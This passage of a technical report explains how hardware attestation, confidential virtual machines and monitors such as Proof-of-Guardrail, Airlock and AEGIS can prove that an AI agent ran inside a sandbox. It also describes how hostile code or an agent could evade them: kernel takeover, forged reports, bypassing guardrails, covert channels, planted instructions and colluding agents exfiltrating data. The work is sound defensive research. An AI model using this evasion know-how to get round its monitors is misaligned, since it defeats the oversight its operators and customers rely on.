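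The result can also go out of date. A successful probe of the seccomp filters or Landlock rules stays current for the rest of the run, because nobody can loosen them. The operator can still change the other restrictions, so those probes are worth repeating at the end, although they would miss a change the operator had already reversed.

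## Attestation rooted in hardware

Inspections and probes can't expose a dishonest host, because whoever controls its kernel can falsify the results and copy any signing key that the host's software holds. Encrypting the key doesn't protect it, since the host has to decrypt it to use it. Running the signing program in its own sandbox doesn't protect it either, because the same kernel enforces that sandbox.

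An attestation device keeps its signing key where the host's software can't read it. The device also fills in most of the message it signs, using measurements that the host's software can't overwrite, and leaves only a small field for the caller's data. If it signed any message it received, a dishonest operator could have it sign "the sandbox was active" when it wasn't. The customer checks the signature against certificates from the hardware's manufacturer, so the operator doesn't have to vouch for the key.

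### Measured boot with a TPM

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip with its own keys and a set of registers for measurements. Software can't write a chosen value into the registers that record start-up. It can only extend a register, which makes the chip combine the old value with a new measurement *m*:

new = *H*(old ‖ *m*)

According to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, which documents an open-source implementation of PC firmware, extending is the only way to change a register's value. The start-up registers return to their initial values when the machine resets.

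During a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and extends a register with the hash before handing over control. Suppose a host starts in three stages: firmware, boot loader and kernel. Real registers hold values such as 256-bit hashes, but a toy function with small numbers shows the effect. In place of *H*, let

new = (7 × old + *m*)² mod 997,

where "mod 997" means the remainder after division by 997. The firmware's measurement is 12, the boot loader's is 45 and the approved kernel's is 78. An altered kernel has the measurement 79.

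| Stage measured | Register after an approved boot | Register with an altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware (12) | 144 | 144 |
| Boot loader (45) | 145 | 145 |
| Kernel (78 or 79) | 243 | 436 |

A verifier that checks for 243 will detect the change. The altered kernel can't prevent this, because the boot loader measured it before it ran. The kernel can extend the register again, but to hide the change it would need a measurement that turns 436 back into 243. Anyone can find one by trial for the toy function (35 works), but nobody knows a practical way to find one for SHA-256. Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, give this one-way property as the reason software can't remove a measurement.

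The first code that runs is called the root of trust for measurement. No earlier stage measures it, so the customer has to trust it. On some machines, a module from the processor's maker measures the first part of the firmware, which leaves less code to trust.

A verifier can't tell from the final value which stage changed, so the firmware also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The log is in ordinary memory, where the host can edit it, so the verifier repeats the calculation over the whole log and checks that the result matches the value in the register. If it does, the verifier can compare each entry with a reference value.

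A typical TPM has 24 registers, of which the first eight cover the firmware and the next eight the operating system. TianoCore's rules exclude from measurement any data that changes between boots, such as the clock, or identifies one machine, such as a serial number. Two hosts of the same model with the same software and settings can therefore produce the same register values, so the customer needs only one set of reference values for both.

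### The signed quote

To obtain evidence, the customer sends the host a nonce. The host passes it to the TPM with a list of registers, and the TPM signs a structure called a quote. According to broken-by-design.fr's *TPM2 Quote*, the quote contains the caller's data (here the nonce), the list of registers and a hash of their values. It also contains clock information, including a count of resets. If the customer gets one quote before the test run and another after it, an unchanged count shows that the host didn't reset in between.

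The chip records the hashes that software sends it and doesn't examine the host itself, so the evidence depends on each stage having measured the next one accurately. A quote also doesn't show where the tests ran, so an operator with two hosts could get a perfect quote from one and run the tests on the other.

Even if the customer knows both came from the same host, the boot registers don't cover the sandbox, because the launcher creates it long after the kernel has started.

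### Why file measurements don't show a sandbox

Linux can continue measuring after boot with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). According to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation, the kernel hashes a file on first access, adds the hash to a log and extends a TPM register, usually number 10. A verifier can check this log against a quote, just as it checks the boot log.

Rules determine which files IMA measures. The default rules in the Linux kernel documentation (2008, since extended) cover every program that runs, libraries that programs load, kernel modules, and files that root opens for reading.

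If the operator builds the sandbox with bubblewrap, the IMA log contains the hash of the bubblewrap program, and it may contain the hash of the policy file if root reads it. The customer can learn that the host ran an approved version of bubblewrap. However, bubblewrap takes its instructions from the command line, which IMA doesn't hash, so a command that creates a network namespace produces the same log entry as one that doesn't.

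The log doesn't show how often a program ran either. IMA keeps a table of the hashes it has recorded and, by default, doesn't record the same contents twice. If the operator ran bubblewrap on Monday, running it again on Tuesday would add no new entry.

The rules can't close this gap, because they can only select from a fixed list of events. Linux kernel documentation lists events such as running a program, loading a module and adding a key, but none for creating a namespace, installing a seccomp filter or applying Landlock rules. The closest is a category for critical kernel data, such as SELinux's state. Kernel developers could use it to measure sandbox settings, but would have to write the code to submit them.

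The log can also omit the code most likely to cause harm. If the tests run as an ordinary user and import a poisoned Python package, the default rules measure the Python interpreter but not the package's source files, because those are neither programs that the kernel starts nor files that root reads. The default rules also skip in-memory filesystems, so a package could write a program to a temporary directory on one and run it unmeasured. An operator can add rules to cover more files, but no rule lets IMA detect changes to memory after the first access, which are outside its documented threat model.

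### Attestation of a confidential virtual machine

A quote from the operator's host leaves the customer with a large trusted computing base. Even if the host runs an approved kernel, an administrator can log in and read the source code in /work or loosen a network rule. A confidential virtual machine protects the guest from the host's kernel and administrators by encrypting the guest's memory and limiting the host's access to it. The tests and their sandbox both run inside the guest, and the customer receives signed evidence about the guest instead of the host.

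AMD's version is called SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes the firmware of a separate security processor, which launches the guest and signs its reports. For the test run, the process is as follows:

1. The host gives the firmware the guest's initial memory. The firmware encrypts it and records a measurement of it.
2. The customer sends a nonce to the software in the guest.
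3. The guest puts data of its choice, including the nonce, into a 64-byte field called REPORT_DATA and asks the firmware for a report. The host carries the request but can't read it, or change it undetected.
4. The firmware adds the launch measurement, the guest's security settings and its own version, then signs the report.
5. The customer checks the signature and the certificates that link the signing key to AMD, then compares the measurement with a reference value.

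The signing key can be derived from secrets unique to the chip or loaded by the host from AMD's key service, according to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. Both kinds of key depend on the reported firmware version. The host can report an older version than the one installed but not a newer one, so the customer can require a version that includes a particular security fix.

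The customer also has to check other fields in the report. If the guest's settings let the host use a debugging command that decrypts guest memory, the operator can read the source code even though the measurement matches. The host can also request a report on the guest, and the field for the guest's privilege level then holds a special value. The customer should reject such a report because the guest's software didn't request it.

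Intel's version, TDX, creates its evidence in two stages. The Linux kernel document *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* explains that a protected software module first produces a report that only the same machine can verify. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, then checks that report and converts it into a quote that the customer can verify remotely. One measurement register covers the guest's firmware and initial configuration, while the runtime registers cover the kernel and its command line. A customer who checked only the first register could accept a guest with an altered kernel.

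Arm's version, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), has protected environments called Realms. *CCA Reference Attestation Token* (Frost, 2026) lists the claims for a Realm, including a nonce and an initial measurement. CCA produces separate but linked attestations for the Realm and the platform beneath it. The verifier needs reference values for the Realm, as well as the platform reference values and verification keys described in IETF's *Arm CCA Endorsements* (2026).

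| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the initial guest | Launch measurement in the report | Build-time register | Realm initial measurement |
| Data from the caller | 64-byte REPORT_DATA | 64-byte REPORTDATA | Realm nonce |
| Source of the signed evidence | Firmware on the security processor | Quoting enclave | Linked platform and Realm attesters |

In all three designs, the measurement is useful only if the customer knows what it should be. The customer can calculate the expected measurement by building the guest image from published source code, provided the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes. If the customer took the expected value from the operator's website, a match would show only that the operator ran the image it chose.

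The initial memory usually doesn't contain the whole disk, so the measured software has to check the disk itself. A common method is to put a hash of the read-only disk in the kernel's command line and include that command line in the measurement. The kernel then checks each block of the disk as it reads it. Otherwise, the host could substitute an altered test runner without changing the launch measurement.

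### Binding the policy digest, the receipt key and the nonce

A launch measurement identifies the guest image but not a policy that the guest loads later. It also doesn't connect the guest to the key that signs the receipts. The guest can use the caller's field to identify the policy and connect itself to the key.

A 32-byte policy digest *p*, a 32-byte hash *K* of the receipt key and a 32-byte nonce *n* take up 96 bytes together, which is too long for a 64-byte field. Software in the guest can hash them together:

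*D* = SHA-512(*L* ‖ *n* ‖ *p* ‖ *K*),

where *L* is a fixed label that identifies this format. SHA-512 produces exactly 64 bytes. The parts have fixed lengths, so joining them isn't ambiguous. For the test run, the launcher inside the guest could use the hash as follows:

1. The launcher receives the nonce *n* from the customer.
2. It creates a new pair of signing keys. The private key stays in the guest's protected memory, and *K* is the hash of the public key.
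3. It loads the policy, computes *p* and applies the restrictions to the process that will run the tests.
4. It reads the restrictions back where it can, runs the probes, and stops if anything fails.
5. It computes *D*, puts it in the caller's field and requests a report.
6. It starts the tests. After the last test process exits, it signs a receipt that contains *n*, *p*, the command and a hash of the results.

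The customer recomputes *D* from the nonce, the policy files and the public key, and compares it with the field in the report. If they match, the customer can use the same public key to check the receipt.

The nonce rules out a report from an earlier run, and *K* stops the operator from pairing a genuine report with a receipt signed by a key on the host. *K* also lets one hardware report support several receipts, although the report is older each time a new receipt relies on it.

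The customer may want the policy fixed before the guest starts. AMD's reports have another field for this, HOST_DATA, which the host fills at launch. According to Go documentation on pkg.go.dev, it is 32 bytes long, the size of a SHA-256 hash. The host could put the agreed digest there, and the measured launcher could refuse to load any policy with a different hash. Because the host chooses the value, the customer still has to compare it with the agreed digest.

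### What the measured software has to guarantee

The hardware doesn't check whether *D* is true. AMD states that the firmware does not interpret REPORT_DATA. If a program in the guest supplies the digest of a strict policy that it never loaded, the firmware signs that digest like any other 64 bytes.

Suppose the operator has two guest images. The first doesn't let the operator log in, and its launcher applies a policy before hashing it. The second gives the operator a root shell, where they can type the same digest into a report request and run the tests unconfined. Both reports have valid signatures and can contain the same *D* for the same nonce and key, so only their launch measurements differ. To rely on the digest in the first report, the customer must read the launcher's code, or trust someone who has, and match the measurement to that code.

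The code also has to keep other programs in the guest from requesting reports. If the tests can reach the device file used to request reports, a poisoned package can obtain a genuine report with any contents it supplies. The launcher can prevent this by leaving that file out of the tests' file tree.

AMD's privilege levels offer a stronger barrier. A guest can have up to four levels, with 0 the most powerful, and software can request a report only for its own level or a less powerful one. If the launcher runs at level 0 and the agent's kernel at level 2, the agent's side can't get a report marked 0, even after the poisoned package takes over that kernel. The customer can then accept only reports marked 0. This requires a separate level-0 program to monitor the agent's side, since an ordinary Linux guest has only one kernel.

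The operator also has to move the proxy for the package mirror off the host, where it is outside the measured image and the customer has no evidence of its rules. The launch measurement can cover the proxy if it runs inside the guest, but it then shares a kernel with the tests unless the operator gives it a separate guest. The operator can keep a second filter on the host as a precaution, though the evidence doesn't cover it.

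Hardware evidence lets a customer trust the measured code and the hardware that measured it, instead of the operator's statement. The improvement is large if the launcher is short and public, because many people can examine it once and every customer can recognise it by its measurement, but small if the image is a general-purpose system with remote administration. A customer who receives only a valid report and a matching policy digest can't tell which case applies.

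### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system that binds an agent's output to attested code. The system covers guardrails rather than kernel sandboxes, but the problem is similar. Guardrails are programs that check an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. A developer who runs an agent as an online service claims to use a particular guardrail, but users can't see whether it runs. The developer wants to prove the claim without revealing the agent's private instructions.

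The design separates public code from private code. A public wrapper program *f* contains the guardrail *g* and its settings. The developer starts *f* in an enclave, an isolated environment whose contents the platform measures, and then loads the private agent *A* into it. The measurement *m* covers *f*, including the guardrail, but not the agent. When a user sends a message *x*, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and produces a response *r*. It then requests an attestation containing *m* and the value

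*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).

The user can verify a response without seeing the agent by calculating the expected measurement from the public source code, checking the platform's signature and recomputing *d*. If everything matches, the attested wrapper produced that response to that message.

Jin and colleagues tested the design with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and replies to people on messaging platforms. They used GPT-5.1 as its model and ran the agent in an AWS Nitro Enclave, where Amazon's hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) isolates and measures the code. This setup protects the user from a dishonest developer who rents the machine, but the user must still trust Amazon.

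Inside the enclave, a start-up script isolates the network and starts a local proxy. OpenClaw can reach a model only through this proxy, which applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. The model runs outside the enclave. So does Llama Guard 3, one of the two guardrail models tested, which the wrapper calls through an online service. The attestation covers the code that makes these calls but not the services that handle them, so the user has to decide whether to trust those services.

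In tests that simulated tampering, the user's checks caught all 10 changes to a line of guardrail code, all 100 changes to a random byte of the attestation and all 100 changes to the response. These results show that the checks work as designed, but the tests didn't include attacks on the enclave or attempts by the agent to bypass the guardrail from inside.

Running in the enclave made each operation slower:

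| Operation | In the enclave | Outside it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 safety check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Response to a ToxicChat example | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 27.8% |
| Response to a FacTool-KBQA example | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

ToxicChat is a set of user messages for testing safety filters, and FacTool-KBQA is a set of factual questions. Loki is an open-source tool that checks claims by searching the web. Generating an attestation took a further 98 ms, and verifying one took 5 ms. Jin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to encryption and network proxies. They report an average slowdown of 34%, although the four increases in the table average 30%. Response times varied widely between requests, so the individual percentages are imprecise.

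The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, while a small machine that could run OpenClaw without an enclave cost $0.0104. That is 18.5 times as much, or about $138 instead of $7.50 for a 30-day month. The enclave needs the larger machine mainly because it keeps its whole system in memory, including a Linux kernel. The ratio would be lower for a job that needs a large machine anyway, as many test suites do.

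In a demonstration on Telegram, a user asked whether to invest $20,000 in a new cryptocurrency token and requested an attestation with the answer. This version hashed only the response, not the question. The response named the token and the amount, but an attested "No" could be presented as the answer to a different question. Attesting the test run's results without the test command would be the equivalent mistake.

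Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should interpret or advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. One reason is that a guardrail can run correctly and still misclassify content. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and find wording that gets past it, so a financial news agent, for example, could give misleading advice along with a valid proof.

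Jin and colleagues' other warning, which matters more for coding agents, is that an agent able to run arbitrary commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail while the attestation still matches. The agent loads after the measurement, so the measurement doesn't cover it. They suggest letting developers load only text prompts, not executable code. A coding agent can't work that way, because its task is to write and run programs. It would need a sandbox inside the enclave to separate those programs from the guardrail and the attestation service, and the measured code would have to set up that sandbox.

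They recommend that users ask for proofs of guardrails that researchers have tested and the wider community accepts, since few users will assess the code themselves. The same approach would suit sandbox launchers, with researchers testing the launchers and users asking for proof that a tested one was used.

### Drafts that combine agent records with platform evidence

Several proposals would give this kind of evidence a common format. Most build on the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a standard format for signed claims about a device or program. The Internet Engineering Task Force published EAT as RFC 9711 in April 2025. The agent proposals are individual submissions and are not standards.

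| Draft | What it adds | Date and stated expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Capability claims for agents | Descriptions of an agent's abilities and constraints | June 2025; December 2025 |
| EAT profile for AI agents, version 01 | Hashes of models and input policies | February 2026; August 2026 |
| Action evidence with platform evidence, version 06 | Signed records of individual actions | August 2026; March 2027 |

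*Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025) proposes claims that list an agent's tools, models and planning methods, as well as constraints such as restricted access to personal data. An outside authority can endorse the claims. The customer could learn from a list of abilities that the agent can execute code, but a constraint written in the token doesn't show that the kernel enforces it.

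In *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, Messous, Morand and Liu (2026) prefer claims that a verifier can compare with a known value, such as a hash of the model's weights. One of their claims, input-policy-digest, could easily mislead the customer in the test run. It identifies the rules about which inputs an agent may work on, such as data from a certain region, and does not cover mounts or system calls. The draft has no specific claim for operating-system restrictions.

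The profile can nest one token inside another. The outer token describes the hardware platform, the next describes the protected environment, and the innermost ones describe the agent and its models. Different owners can sign different layers, and specialised verifiers can check each one. If one layer fails, the verifier must reject the whole token unless its policy allows partial trust. Messous and colleagues recommend but do not require tying the claims to hardware where it is available, so a customer who receives such a token still has to check whether hardware signed any of it.

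*Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes linking records of an agent's actions to evidence about the platform. Each record contains hashes of the authority for the action, the request and the outcome, plus a reference to the platform evidence. The platform's signed evidence can also cover a hash of the outcome, so that nobody can swap in a different outcome later. Sokolov stresses that this combination doesn't make a self-reported action an independently observed fact. In the draft, Sokolov asks the relevant working group whether existing mechanisms already cover the idea.

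Extending a TPM register with a hash of each record gives the register a different final value for every record, so the verifier can't keep a list of accepted values. Sokolov's solution is to keep a reference value for the approved state before the record. The verifier starts from that value, repeats the extensions in the log, and checks that the result matches the signed quote.

Sokolov tested the platform half of the design using Veraison, an open-source verifier, and a TPM simulated in software. The verifier accepted a quote with the expected register values and rejected two others, one with a different outcome and one with an altered byte. The experiment didn't include the full agent record or a hardware key, so it tested the cryptographic checks but not the protection of a real chip.

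It also found that the verifier's standard TPM scheme never compared the nonce in the quote with the one for the current session, so an old quote with a valid signature and the right register values could have passed as new. Sokolov recommends that the scheme extract the nonce from the signed data and that the verifier's policy reject any mismatch. If the verifier can't make the comparison, the customer's own software has to do it before accepting the evidence.

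## When the host or the sandbox is compromised

Suppose the customer learns, a month after the test run, that an attacker had controlled the operator's host or the guest in which the tests ran. The customer still has a receipt, a hardware report and the test results, but how much these prove depends on what the attacker controlled and from when.

| What happened | What the customer should stop relying on | What survives |
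|---|---|---|
| The host was hostile before it launched anything | Inspections, probes, logs, and receipts signed with a key the host holds | The processor's report on a confidential virtual machine |
| An intruder took over the host later | Any host record that nobody outside held before the takeover | Records that left the host in time, and the processor's reports |
| The tests took over the kernel of their own guest | Anything the guest signed afterwards, including the receipt for the run | The launch measurement, as a fact about the start, and records kept outside the guest |

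### A host that was hostile before launch

When an inspector reads the link /proc/4120/ns/net, the kernel generates the answer at that moment, normally from its own record of process 4120. A kernel that the operator has modified can return the identifier of a separate network namespace while the tests run on the host's own network. The same kernel supplies the mount list, the user map and the control-group limits, so comparing these answers won't reveal the false identifier if the operator keeps them consistent.

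Probes also fail, because the kernel can identify the process making each system call. The operator can therefore make the kernel refuse a forbidden write from the probe but carry out the same write for the tests.

The kernel can also read any signing key that the host's software uses, so the operator can sign a receipt for a sandboxed run that never took place.

With a confidential virtual machine, the host no longer produces the evidence. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) assumes a hypervisor that can write to any host memory, choose which physical memory backs the guest, inject interrupts, and pause or copy the guest. The processor encrypts the guest's memory and registers and detects tampering with them. If the operator starts a different guest, its launch measurement differs from the reference value. The design doesn't guarantee availability, so the host can still deny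 the guest resources or switch it off. The customer therefore can't tell whether a missing report is due to an outage or a refusal.

### A host taken over later

If an intruder takes over an honest operator's system in October, the customer can still rely on a September receipt that the customer received, or a transparency log registered, before the takeover. A September date alone isn't enough, because the intruder can backdate receipts.

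Investigators rarely know *c* exactly. They usually find the intruder's first visible trace, which may come weeks after the break-in. The customer should therefore set *c* to the earliest plausible time of the takeover.

A TPM quote doesn't show when a host was compromised, and may not show that it was compromised at all. An exploit against the running kernel changes memory without changing the boot registers, so a quote taken afterwards still matches the reference values. Tests run inside a confidential virtual machine are better protected, because controlling the host doesn't give an intruder control of the guest's memory.

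### Measurement and use

The processor computes the launch measurement once and copies it into every later report on that guest. Suppose the test run goes as follows:

- At 9:00 the guest starts, with the launch measurement *M*.
- At 9:01 the customer checks a report that contains *M* and a nonce, then sends the source code.
- At 9:08 the poisoned package exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel and takes control of it.
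- At 9:20 the customer asks for another report with a new nonce, and the processor signs one that also contains *M*.

The report from 9:20 is genuine, and *M* is still the correct hash of what started at 9:00. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurement is 20 minutes old. Asad and colleagues call the measurement "identity, not behavior". A vulnerable kernel has the same launch measurement before and after someone exploits it. Newer AMD reports contain some current facts, such as the running firmware version, but these describe the platform beneath the guest.

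Once the package controls the guest's kernel, it can request reports with data of its choice. If the launcher shares that kernel, the package can also read the receipt key from memory. If the launcher runs separately at a higher privilege level, the processor marks the package's reports with the kernel's less privileged level, and the customer can reject them. The launcher signs the receipt after the last test exits, so the package has the whole run to take control. The customer keeps the report that the launcher requested before the tests began. If the launcher's code is sound, that report shows that the launcher had applied the policy by then.

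On Arm and Intel machines, software can also extend runtime registers while the guest runs. A launcher could extend one with the policy digest before starting the tests. An attacker could add entries later but couldn't remove that one. But an exploit adds no entry of its own, so unchanged registers don't prove that the kernel is still sound.

Starting a new guest with a new receipt key for every run limits the damage, because an attacker who steals the key in one run can't use it to sign receipts for another. To protect the record of the compromised run, the operator has to put the signer and the code that enforces the rules on a separate kernel from the tests.

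### Airlock's two confidential machines

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from OpenShell on this principle. If OpenShell runs inside one confidential virtual machine, the host can't reach its supervisor, but an agent that takes over the kernel can. Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines on Arm's architecture. The workload machine contains the agent and its tools, and the Airlock machine contains the supervisor, credentials, policies and log.

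The workload machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently. It has two virtual devices, one for network sockets and one for files, and software in the Airlock machine serves both. The two machines exchange data through memory that no other machine can access.

Arm's trusted firmware sets up this memory after checking that each machine's policy identifies the other by its launch measurement. It then removes all memory that the workload machine shared with the host and prevents any further sharing. Nobody can change this arrangement while the machines run, and the Airlock machine's attestation covers it.

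A connection to the package mirror would go through these steps:

1. A small process in the workload machine, called the broker, intercepts the call and forwards it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of web request against the policy.
3. If the connection is encrypted, the log service records it and waits until a ledger outside the machine confirms the record.
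4. The Airlock machine opens the connection through its own network card. The agent has only fake credentials, and the supervisor substitutes the real ones in approved requests.

A package that takes over the workload's kernel can bypass the broker and invent requests, but the supervisor checks those the same way it checks real ones.

The Airlock machine also supplies the workload machine's files, including its root directory, and checks each request against a list of permitted paths. Some rules apply only to certain users, but the workload's kernel supplies the user number in each request, so a package that controls this kernel can claim to be any user in the workload. After a takeover, the only file limits that still hold are therefore the loosest ones the policy gives any of those users. In the test run, "write only to /work" would still hold only if it also applied to the workload's root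 user.

### Records anchored outside the machine

The log service records a hash of each policy that takes effect, the decision on each file request, each new connection from the sandbox, and everything sent to the network. To save space, it summarises the reads and writes on an open file in one record. It links the records by their hashes and groups them, by default every two seconds. It sends each group to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service where customers can add entries but cannot change or remove them.

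The log service writes a record every ten seconds, even if the agent does nothing. A verifier can therefore tell an idle agent from a log that stopped early, which isn't possible with a simple chain of receipts.

The Airlock machine connects its log to the attested software by putting two hashes into its attestation token at start-up, one of its ledger key's certificate and one that identifies the current boot. The token is the first record in the chain. If an attacker copies a genuine token to the head of a forged chain, the chain will fail the check because the forged entries carry a different key or identify a different boot.

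If an attacker later takes over the Airlock machine too, the entries already in the ledger stay intact. The attacker can erase only the records of the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and name lookups. A new encrypted connection can't proceed until the ledger has recorded it. But each ledger entry holds at most 8 KiB. If a group of records is larger, the entry gives the number of records left out. The contents of those records are kept only in the machine's own copy.

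### Guarantees and exclusions

Airlock's trusted computing base consists of the processor, its firmware (including Abdollahi and colleagues' additions) and everything in the Airlock machine. To rely on the history that survives a takeover of that machine, the verifier must also trust the outside ledger. The agent, the broker, the workload's kernel, the host's operating system and the hypervisor may all be hostile and work together.

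| Guarantee | Limit |
|---|---|
| File and network requests stay subject to the policy after the agent takes over its kernel | The policy may permit a harmful request, and a permitted service may be misused |
| The agent can't read the real credentials | A service may repeat a credential in its reply |
| The host can't read or alter data that passes between the two machines | The host can still delay or stop either machine |
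| The agent can't alter the log | Once the Airlock machine falls, only records already in the ledger can be trusted |

Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, and they acknowledge that covert channels remain. A covert channel passes data through something that wasn't meant to carry it, such as the timing of requests. The workload machine still needs the host's help with some device settings, so a malicious package and a dishonest host could exchange data through them. In the test run, source code might leave this way without appearing in the log. Airlock removes the easier routes between the two but doesn't guarantee that it removes them all.

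The Airlock machine also runs a full Linux kernel. By default, that kernel handles the workload's socket data itself, which is faster but gives a hostile workload a way to attack it. The claim that the boundary will hold is based on an analysis of the design. The published evaluation measures speed and doesn't include attempts to break out.

### How Airlock performed

No processor with Arm's confidential-computing features was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues built Airlock. They used an emulator to check that it worked and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board. Software on the board imitated the missing features, so the timings only approximate those of the intended hardware.

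The agent OpenClaw ran 12 tasks, six times each in every configuration. The baseline was ordinary OpenShell in a single confidential machine, so the figures measure the overhead of using two machines instead of one, but not that of memory protection.

| Measurement | One confidential machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip of a 64-byte message, median | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs |
| Round trip of a 256 KB message, median | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs |
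| Time per task, mean | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |
| Time per task outside the model and remote tools, mean | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |

Short messages are fast because the two machines can signal each other without involving the host. A signal and its reply took 9.9 µs, compared with 38.5 µs through the host. Bulk transfers between the machines ran 51% to 70% slower than transfers within one machine. Even the slowest rate, 4.1 gigabits per second, was above the 2.5 gigabits per second that the board's network card can carry, so downloads from a package mirror would hardly slow down.

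Most file operations were no more than 14% slower. The exception was a write that the program forces onto the disk before continuing, which took 2.5 times as long. This would noticeably slow a test suite that commits many small database transactions.

Waiting for the outside ledger added 259 ms to each new encrypted connection. Tasks averaged 14.6 such connections, and their mean time rose from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds, about 11% above the single machine. Model calls took more than 70% of the time in the comparison, so the 11% figure understates the slowdown in everything else. The 33% increase in the remaining time is a better guide to how much a test suite would slow down, because a test suite makes no model calls.

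### Repeated attestation in AEGIS

Airlock prevents forbidden requests and records the others. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, which monitors what an agent does and reacts when the agent breaks a rule. AEGIS is designed for research computing clusters, where an agent works with its user's full permissions and an attacker may plant instructions in shared files.

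Each agent gets a profile of permitted files, servers, tools and data volumes. A daemon (a background program) on each machine uses probes in the kernel to observe the agent's system calls. By default, the daemon signs a bundle once a second that contains the agent's accesses, the amount of data it moved and a hash of its process state. A central verifier compares the bundle with the profile. The cluster's scheduler can slow the job, withdraw its access to shared files, suspend it or end it, depending on how serious a violation is.

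In AEGIS, "attestation" means that software on the machine signs its own observations, and no hardware verifies the kernel that supplies them. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, daemon and scheduler are trustworthy, and acknowledge that the probes don't protect against a malicious kernel. A customer who doesn't trust the operator therefore gains little from the signatures. If the tests took over the machine's kernel, the bundles that had already reached the verifier would be unaffected, but later ones could be false.

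The probes also watch only six system calls. File and network operations that programs queue through io_uring would need probes of their own.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks, three times each: planted instructions in a shared file, hostile content in a shared temporary directory, a compromised tool, and two agents that cooperate to move data out. AEGIS detected every attack in every trial, after a median of about 500 ms. That figure follows from the test's design, because the attacks always began halfway through an interval:

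| Interval between bundles | Median time to detection | Processor time used by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 50.2 ms | 0.439% |
| 1 s | 500.2 ms | 0.039% |
| 10 s | 5.00 s | 0.0039% |

An attack that begins just after a bundle goes out would go undetected for almost the whole interval. In the tests, the median amount of data an attack sent before detection was at most 519 bytes, but a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 125 MB in a second, enough for the entire source code of many projects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS can contain a violation but not prevent its first step.

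Three successes in three trials are weak evidence. At 95% confidence, the system could still miss the same attack up to 63% of the time, by the formula that Singh and Srinivasa's figures follow. Software that applies fixed rules to a scripted attack normally gives the same result each time, so the greater uncertainty is about unscripted attacks.

In a separate set of simulated runs, the rules closely fit the attacks. Removing any one of four specialised checks let exactly one attack through, and a profile with only path rules caught none. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but that sample is too small to predict how often it would interrupt a busy cluster.

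### Firmware revocation

Airlock and every other design based on confidential machines fail if an attacker can forge the processor's reports. AMD's protection against this depends on tying the signing key to the firmware version. In simplified form, the chip starts with a root secret *s*₂₅₅ and computes a secret for each lower version number *v*:

*s*ᵥ₋₁ = *H*(*s*ᵥ).

Version 5 firmware can compute the secrets for versions 4 and below but not the one for version 6. If someone finds a flaw in version 5 and steals its secret, AMD publishes version 6, and customers effectively revoke the flawed firmware by rejecting reports from anything older. The thief can't sign reports as version 6.

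In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root secret from an AMD EPYC Milan, a first-generation SEV-SNP processor. Anyone with the root secret can compute the secret for every firmware version and forge a report that claims the firmware is fully updated. Requiring a minimum version therefore no longer protects the customer on those chips.

AMD says in *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, its security brief on the first stage of this work, that it fixed the flaw in 2021 and that current firmware isn't vulnerable. Shen and Qin report AMD's reply that the later stage required no action because it depends on the first.

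The reply is reassuring for an honest operator who keeps the firmware up to date, but it doesn't address the customer's worry about a dishonest operator, who chooses what firmware the machine starts with. The version number in the report was supposed to reveal a return to old firmware, but a forged report would hide it. Since AMD issues separate certificates for each processor family, the customer can refuse every report from the Milan family, though this also excludes honest operators with older machines.

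Revocation works as intended for many other flaws. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a weakness on some newer processors that could let a host administrator compromise a guest's integrity, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes another that could corrupt a guest's state. AMD has issued or scheduled firmware fixes for both. AMD also says a guest can use its attestation report to confirm that the fix is active for a flaw in how processors load microcode, their internal instructions.

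Asad and colleagues describe several checks that a customer can make in a current AMD report:

| What to require in the report | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| A minimum firmware version | Flaws that an update has fixed |
| The relevant fixes active at launch and now | A machine with new firmware on which a fix isn't active |
| A completed memory check at start-up | One class of physical attack on memory |
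| Ciphertext hiding required and active | A host that learns from patterns in encrypted memory |

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) points out that nobody can recall data released after a successful attestation, even if the attested state later changes. If the customer sends the source code in June and learns of a firmware flaw in July, a stricter rule protects only later runs.

### Physical attacks and the vendors' replies

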